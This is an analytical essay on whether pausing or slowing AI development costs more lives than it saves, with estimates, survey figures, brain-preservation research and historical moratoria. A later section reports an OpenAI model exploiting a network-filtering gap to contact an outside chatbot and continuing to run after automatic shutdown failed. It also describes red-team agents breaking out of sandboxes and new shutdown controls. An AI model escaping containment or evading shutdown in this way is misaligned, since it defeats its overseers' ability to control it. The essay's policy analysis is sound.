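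Holding back a finished model for two months need not delay medicine, because the company could give access only to biomedical researchers. But the wait adds little safety if the company spends those months using the model to build a stronger one.

Restrictions on existing models hurt people who already benefit from them. If a government banned chatbots from giving medical advice, a woman who lives hours from a doctor would lose that advice this year, and the ban wouldn't delay superintelligence. Some restrictions make sense for other reasons. A model that refuses detailed questions about dangerous viruses may prevent an attack, even if it sometimes frustrates people designing vaccines.

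A halt to all AI research would also stop the safety research that is supposed to make the wait worthwhile. Hardly anyone proposes this, but some proposals come fairly close. Bostrom describes Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. People who build medical AI use many of the same chips and algorithms, so a ban that broad would need exceptions for their work.

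### "Now or never"

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to give up AI's benefits forever. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, and Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring AI about as fast as possible. They think the choice is between rushing ahead, which would kill everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly, so they call "now or never" a false choice. They argue that people who would die during a delay lose nothing by it, because superintelligence would kill them too.

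That argument depends on their near-certainty about the danger. If launching today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, a dying patient still alive at the launch would have an 80% chance of surviving it. The length of the delay matters too. Bostrom notes that the treaty they propose has no end date, and a woman of 85 would almost certainly not live through a 30-year wait.

Yudkowsky and Soares call for faster progress on other things that might help people alive today: ordinary biomedical research, such as work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines; AI tools built for narrow medical purposes; and brain preservation. The earlier estimates of deaths from delay already assume that ordinary research continues, so it would make up for more of the loss only if it got more funding. The US National Institutes of Health could spend ten times as much on the biology of ageing as it did in 2022 and still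 use less than a tenth of its budget.

### Narrow tools and general agents

Barnett doubts that narrow tools can do much. He expects AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to matter far less for health than general-purpose agents that can take over many kinds of human work. People fear such agents because the agents could do almost anything a skilled person can, but the same ability would let them speed up science. In his view, removing the danger would make the agents less useful.

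So far, specialised systems have the clearer record with patients. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Rentosertib came from specialised software. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which saves biologists a great deal of time, though a chemist can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein will help anyone.

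General models have mostly helped doctors and researchers read, write and program, but some of the models' scientific suggestions have also worked in the laboratory. In 2025 a Google system built on its general model Gemini suggested existing drugs that then slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in dishes. The same year OpenAI and a biotechnology company, Retro Biosciences, trained a small model derived from GPT-4o on protein data and used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. If companies stopped training stronger general models, researchers could still make other narrow tools like this one from existing models.

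This record doesn't refute Barnett, because he is talking about agents that can replace scientists. Models have only recently come close to doing so in some fields, and any drug they designed this year would still spend years in trials. Barnett is probably right that narrow tools alone would not bring a century of medical progress in a decade.

However, he seems to overstate how closely usefulness and danger are linked. An AI that designs antibodies doesn't need to know how to break into computers or build its own successor, and those abilities are much of why people fear losing control. Narrow tools are dangerous too, and Bostrom warns that specialised systems could help more people make new and deadlier biological weapons. But slowing general models would not remove that danger, and patients can get some of the benefits of AI without the agents that worry Yudkowsky most.

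Delaying general AI does less harm if narrow tools can provide even some of its benefits. In the middle case from earlier, AI would prevent 7 million deaths a year. If narrow tools would prevent a quarter of those anyway, delaying general AI by a year would lead to about 5 million deaths. To save as many lives in expectation as it lost, the delay would have to cut catastrophe risk by 0.06 percentage points, rather than the 0.08 needed without those tools.

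### Preserving the brains of people who die waiting

Suppose a woman dies in 2029, technicians preserve her brain, and doctors revive her in 2075 and cure her disease. If slower AI delays her revival by ten years, she wakes in 2085 and still gets the cure, which she would have missed without preservation.

Supporters assume that the physical structure of the brain, especially the connections between its cells, stores memory and personality. If so, a person might survive even if all brain activity stopped. Surgeons already rely on this for short periods when they cool patients until their hearts stop and their brains show no electrical activity. Patients routinely recover fully after half an hour in that state.

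*Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap, describes two main ways of making the pause much longer. One replaces much of the brain's water with antifreeze chemicals called cryoprotectants and cools the tissue until it turns to glass without forming ice. The other begins with a fixative such as formaldehyde, which locks proteins in place. Fixation preserves structure very well but alters the chemistry, so warming the brain would not be enough to restart it. Revival would take machines that can repair a brain molecule by molecule, or a way to read its structure and run it on a computer. Someone who thinks the computer version would be a mere copy would conclude that the original patient had lost the benefit.

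The best evidence for fixation comes from the startup Nectome. Its own account, *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, describes a three-day demonstration on a rabbit and a pig. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth watched, put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them, and imaged pieces from randomly chosen parts of the brains. He and fellow neuroscientist Sebastian Seung could trace individual neurons through the images. But the procedure had to begin while the animals' hearts were still beating, which the law does not allow for people.

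Adapting the method to begin after death took nine years. Nectome found that it has about 12 minutes after the heart stops. According to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026), Nectome's team inserts a catheter after roughly ten minutes. In a pig, the surgery took four and a half minutes, and the brain's connections again appeared traceable. Future Timeline (2026) notes that the pig study did not recover any brain activity, consciousness or memory.

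Results in people have been much worse, mainly because of delays. Nectome's best-preserved human brain came from a 46-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. Work began about 90 minutes after he died, and Hayworth doesn't think the connections are traceable. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in Germany with ALS who chose an assisted death and asked for her brain to be preserved. Police and prosecutors had to release her body first, and doctors removed her brain 20 hours after she died. Some synapses, the junctions between brain cells, were still visible, but the tissue was badly damaged.

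Cryoprotectants also spread slowly through a brain immersed in them. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) found that whole human brains needed about nine months, and they checked the fine structure only in samples from dogs. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses samples from a 73-year-old cancer patient whose brain received cryoprotectant without fixation. After four years in storage, the samples had shrunk severely but still had recognisable synapses and no obvious ice damage.

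Only the method without fixatives has restored any function, and only in small pieces of tissue. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) kept slices of mouse hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, in a glassy state for up to a week. After rewarming, the cells became active again and their synapses could still strengthen with use, as happens in learning. They strengthened by 38% on average, compared with 58% in fresh slices, a difference that could be due to chance. But the slices were a third of a millimetre thick and cooled at about 130°C a second, far faster than anyone could cool a whole human brain. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports similar recovery in small clusters of lab-grown human brain tissue.

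Nobody has shown that a mammal's memories survive either method, and nobody has revived any of the several hundred people in storage. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American doctors about a hypothetical patient preserved within minutes, with her brain intact down to the synapses. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that enough information remained for someone to revive her one day. Neuroscientists in an earlier survey gave 40%. These are guesses about ideal conditions, collected by researchers who work in the field. Her storage would also have to last, and somebody would have to be able and willing to revive her. If each of those had an even chance, her overall chance of revival would fall from 25.5% to about 6%.

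Yudkowsky and Soares say that brain preservation offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. Since they expect such an AI to kill everyone, even a 6% chance that preservation works would be enough to make them right. But preservation with those odds would be a poor substitute for a launch that would probably go well. The 85-year-old in the earlier example had an 80% chance of living to benefit if AI launched today, and an 18% chance if it launched in ten years. Preservation with a 6% chance of working would raise the 18% to about 22%. To make up for the delay, preservation would have to work about 86% of the time.

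Few dying people could get a good preservation now. A team has to be at the bedside when the heart stops, so Nectome plans to work with terminally ill people who choose an assisted death. That excludes anyone who dies suddenly or lives where assisted dying is illegal, and patients would have to give up some of the time they had left. Nectome's advance price is $100,000. The quality of preservation could improve if the law allowed it to start before the heart stops. In the survey, 44% of doctors thought this should be legal once a patient who has chosen an assisted death is unconscious, while 29% disagreed.

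### Why a late pause may add more safety

If a month's pause delays treatments by a month no matter when it happens, the pause should come when a month of safety research achieves the most. Bostrom expects this "safety windfall" to come just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and before they release it widely. Researchers could then, for instance, raise the system's abilities slowly while looking for failures.

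At his assumed rates, if the risk is 20%, a month of research before the system exists removes about 0.08 percentage points of risk. In the first three and a half months after it exists, each month removes about 1.7 points, roughly 20 times as much. Over the next year the rate falls to 0.3 points a month, and then to about 0.04. Even if AI would save everyone who died in the meantime, a month's delay breaks even if it removes about 0.06 points. Delaying a month before the system exists is therefore barely worthwhile, and once it exists there is little reason to wait more than about 16 months.

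These rates are guesses, and they may understate the value of an early pause if governments used it to build the means of pausing later. Without an agreement, a leading company's rivals may be too close behind for it to stop when stopping would help most. But Bostrom worries that if people see an early pause achieve nothing, they will refuse a later one. Warnings that come years too soon could have the same effect by discrediting the people who gave them.

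### How a pause could lose the benefits for good

A moratorium that politicians introduce as a short break may become permanent. How much this would harm people alive today depends on what AI would have given them. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise let people live 1,400 years. Then each percentage point of probability that a pause never ends cancels the benefit of cutting catastrophe risk by nearly 0.8 points. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the figure falls to about 0.13 points. People who expect the most from AI therefore have the most reason to worry about a pause becoming permanent.

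A pause could also raise the risk of a catastrophe that would deny everyone the benefits of AI. Development might continue in secret or in countries less willing to cooperate. Bostrom expects that if the rules exempted national security, work would shift from companies to the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends and nobody has had time to learn from the systems in between. In an extreme case, people could build dangerous AI on home computers, where no government could control it. Restarting in small steps or limiting chip production would make the leap less sudden, but limiting chip production could also hold back medical AI.

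Bostrom finds a voluntary pause relatively attractive, with the leading company using up some of its lead. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent, but at present it could last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer. He thinks one that came from a mass movement against AI would be harder to lift than one experts designed for practical reasons. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would stop work from moving elsewhere, but it would also leave nowhere for AI development to resume if governments never lifted it. He suggests a more limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

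### Technologies that governments restricted

Some restrictions have lasted for decades. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, largely because of noise, and the ban stood until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. After American law put LSD and psilocybin in its most restrictive category in 1970, research on their medical uses almost stopped for about 30 years. A gap that long is nearly as bad as a permanent ban for someone who is 60 when it begins.

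Other pauses ended quickly. The scientists who stopped some genetic-engineering experiments in 1974 agreed on safety rules the next year, and by 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause under new rules in 2017. In both cases, people had a fairly specific problem to solve, and many of the researchers wanted to get back to work. A pause in AI might be easier to end if it had a similarly specific problem to solve and an expiry date, although a fixed date could also lead developers to launch the AI before it was safe.

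Restrictions can also lead people to work in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

When one country holds a technology back, others can still develop it. American regulators approved no construction of new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, partly because of costs and weak demand, while France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. A worldwide ban on AI would leave no country free to develop it. But AI has far more users than supersonic aircraft ever had, and companies and armed forces have much stronger reasons to want it back. A pause in AI therefore seems more likely to end too early, or to drive work into secrecy, than to last forever, unless an accident turned the public against AI for a generation.

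## Testing the slogan that slowing AI kills

The best-known statement that slowing AI kills people comes from Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes, and he calls deaths that the missing AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He doesn't say how many deaths, or how long a deceleration he has in mind. His examples of deaths that AI could prevent are those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Many proposals to slow AI would hardly affect the prevention of car crashes, because companies could keep improving driverless cars without training stronger general models.

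Andreessen also lists "existential risk" as one of the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He says his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas, which is hard to reconcile with accusing anyone of murder.

His views reached politicians quickly. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him and would host him as a star guest at an AI forum the following week. A critic in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and pointed out that AI might also end lives.

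### The slogan in 2025 and 2026

Domingos and Barnett have since supplied the kind of numbers Andreessen left out. Politicians who oppose slowing AI have mostly made other arguments. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He mentioned health care among its uses but talked mainly about jobs, industry and American leadership.

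On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's investment firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast about the manifesto. By September the heads of several leading AI companies publicly favoured slowing down. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay on 12 September and that Altman and Musk agreed with it within hours. Two days later President Trump called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy". He had already rejected pacing because he thought it would give China an advantage.

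Amodei accepts much of Andreessen's argument about lives lost to slower AI. His father died of a disease that soon became curable, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", but also that building it too fast is reckless. OpenAI has said it will push for international standards on when AI development should slow or stop.

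So the argument about deaths seems to have become less prominent in politics than the argument about China.

### Three claims in one slogan

Someone who says that slowing AI kills may mean any of three things.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Slowing AI has an opportunity cost in lives | Slower AI makes a treatment arrive later, some people die before it reaches them, and nothing else would have saved them |
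| Slowing AI costs more lives than it saves | The deaths from later treatments outnumber the deaths that slowing prevents, including deaths in a possible catastrophe |
| People who slow AI are killers | Their decision leads to deaths, and causing deaths in this way counts as killing |

A long delay would very likely have an opportunity cost, which is what people give up by choosing one thing over another. AI would probably have helped to cure something in that time. Earlier technologies show that such losses can be large. Andreessen's example is nuclear power, which he thinks excessive caution held back. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, mostly by replacing coal. The link between fewer reactors and more deaths was fairly clear, because countries that built fewer reactors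 burned more coal, and researchers knew roughly how many people coal smoke killed. Nobody yet knows which treatments a delay in AI would affect.

Andreessen's word "any" makes his version too strong. A delay causes no deaths if patients would have waited just as long for clinics anyway, or if the AI would have killed everyone soon after its launch.

The claim that slowing AI kills more people than it saves also requires an estimate of how many people slowing would save. Andreessen offers none. He treats existential risk as a bad idea, which in effect puts the number at zero, so any deaths caused by delay are enough to show that slowing does more harm than good. This may be why people move so easily from claiming that slowing AI kills people to claiming that it kills more than it saves.

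It is hard to defend treating the risk from AI as zero. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The researchers could be wrong, and some of the outcomes they had in mind might leave most people alive. Their answers also don't show how much of the danger a delay would remove. But anyone who leaves the danger out of the calculation has to explain why more than half of these researchers are mistaken.

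Amodei and Piper both accept that delay costs lives and still think that slowing AI would save more.

The accusation of murder needs a further moral premise, about when delaying a rescue counts as killing, and no death count can supply it.

### Eleven days at OpenAI

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. About 170,000 people die each day, so the slogan, taken literally, implies that this 11-day pause killed about 1.9 million people.

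That number depends on five assumptions:

1. **The pause delayed AI progress as a whole by 11 days.** It applied to one company. If a rival was going to build the important medical system first, OpenAI's pause may have delayed nothing. On the other hand, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model involved and plans a fresh run, so that model may arrive more than 11 days late.
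2. **Medical discoveries will come 11 days later as a result.** This is true only of discoveries that need stronger models than researchers already have.
3. **Trials, factories and hospitals will have to wait for those discoveries.** Otherwise, some or all of the delay disappears.
4. **The treatments would have prevented every death in the world from the day they arrived.**
5. **Nothing else would have prevented any of those deaths.**

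The earlier estimates of deaths prevented by AI allow for the last two assumptions and for the chance that AI never delivers such treatments. The table applies these estimates to the pause. The last column shows the result if the pause delayed treatments by only one day, perhaps because other companies made up most of the lost progress.

| Deaths a year that AI would prevent | Treatments come 11 days late | Treatments come one day late |
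|---|---|---|
| All deaths (the literal slogan) | 1.9 million | 170,000 |
| 41 million (high case) | 1.2 million | 110,000 |
| 7 million (middle case) | 210,000 | 19,000 |
| 450,000 (low case) | 14,000 | 1,200 |

If the pause didn't delay treatments, the answer is zero in every row. A defensible statement would be that if the pause delays AI-derived treatments, roughly 1,000 to 110,000 more people can be expected to die without them for each day of delay, mostly years from now. This is much less memorable than 1.9 million deaths. It also doesn't establish whether OpenAI was right to pause, because it leaves out any safety the company gained.

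One of OpenAI's research models was supposed to be working offline, but it found a gap in the network filtering and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

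During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed before training resumed without internet access. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. By November OpenAI had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

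Even if the pause did lead to 1.9 million deaths, it would have saved as many lives on average by lowering the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 4,400. In the middle case, with an 11-day delay to treatments, a reduction of one in 40,000 would be enough. It is hard to say whether the pause achieved that. Contacting a chatbot is a long way from killing anyone, and OpenAI might have fixed the same flaws without stopping. But a company that can't reliably switch off a misbehaving model will have much more trouble with a stronger one, so a reduction of that size seems quite possible.

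OpenAI had also slowed down before its September pause. In August 2026 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. At 170,000 deaths a day, that would add another 2.4 million to the slogan's total. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes other changes that may have slowed research more than the two weeks did. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold with no end date, and its new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Counting only the days of an announced pause leaves out such changes. Anthropic has paused some advanced training too, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

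On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI also postponed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A release delay affects patients only through what outside researchers would have done with the model in the meantime. Adding the release delay to the training pause and multiplying the total by 170,000 would count some days twice.

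### "Haste kills"

People who want AI to slow down have their own slogan. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes the exchange as an example of Anthropic using existential risk as marketing.

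One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 83 million deaths on average. If haste adds a point, it is therefore easy to say that haste kills 83 million people, more than the number who die in a year from all causes. This claim has the same form as Andreessen's, and also needs every link in a chain to hold:

- Developers who went more slowly would use the time to make AI safer.
- Less careful developers would not overtake them and cancel the improvement.
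- The catastrophes they avoided would have killed everyone, or nearly everyone.
- Slowing down would not add comparable dangers, such as a war during the delay.

Testing a slogan about speed requires comparing the outcomes of going faster and going slower. Hubinger's 10% and the 63 million people who die each year are both totals, so neither measures the difference that speed makes. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone whether it arrives in 2030 or 2035. Arrival in 2030 rather than 2035 would then add no risk, although any catastrophe would come five years sooner.

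The 83 million is also an average of two outcomes. If haste adds one percentage point of risk, there is a 99% chance that the extra risk kills nobody and a 1% chance that it kills 8.3 billion people. Neither outcome is a disaster on the scale of the Second World War, which is what someone who hears "83 million deaths" may picture.

An opponent of haste could likewise claim that OpenAI would have killed 2.5 million people had it not paused its training for 11 days, but that figure is no more reliable than the 1.9 million. It assumes that slowing AI for a year would cut extinction risk by one percentage point and that each day contributes equally. Eleven days would then cut the risk by 0.03 points, which would save 2.5 million lives on average. But one company's pause is not a worldwide slowdown, and no one knows whether those particular days mattered more or less than others. Calling people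 killers for rushing would require a moral premise too.

Haste might also delay the benefits it was meant to bring. The journalist John Thornhill argues in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) that a disaster could set off a furious public backlash and an overreaction by regulators. Suppose rushing would bring cures a year sooner but had a 10% chance of causing an accident that led to a 15-year ban. That risk would delay cures by a year and a half on average, more than the year gained. If the chance were 5%, rushing would still bring cures sooner on average. These numbers are invented, but an investor who wants cures as soon as possible should estimate the real ones.

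### Delay is not free

The slogan is right that delay can cause deaths even when nobody intends it to. If general models would have found some of the cures, slowing those models also delays those cures, even though the critic in Fortune was probably correct that hardly anyone wanted to slow down AI in medicine. A company can easily overlook this. When OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", it did not mention patients.

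Short delays matter as well, even an 11-day delay to a drug that takes ten years to develop. Suppose a regulator approves drugs only at meetings held every 91 days. An 11-day delay usually changes nothing, because the drug is still ready for the same meeting. But about 12% of the time the drug misses that meeting and patients wait another 91 days, so the average delay is still 11 days.

Few people claim that delaying AI does no harm, but some come close. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares worrying that it might to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again.

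Whether the stakes are minuscule depends on how much AI would improve medicine and on who counts. Suppose a ten-year halt cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, which would save 830 million people on average. The delay in treatments would cause about 4.5 million deaths in the low case, 70 million in the middle case and 410 million in the high case. "Minuscule" seems fair in the low case, or to anyone who gives full weight to future generations. Someone who counts only people alive today and expects AI to transform medicine could still support the halt, but would have to accept that it might cause about half as many deaths as it prevented.
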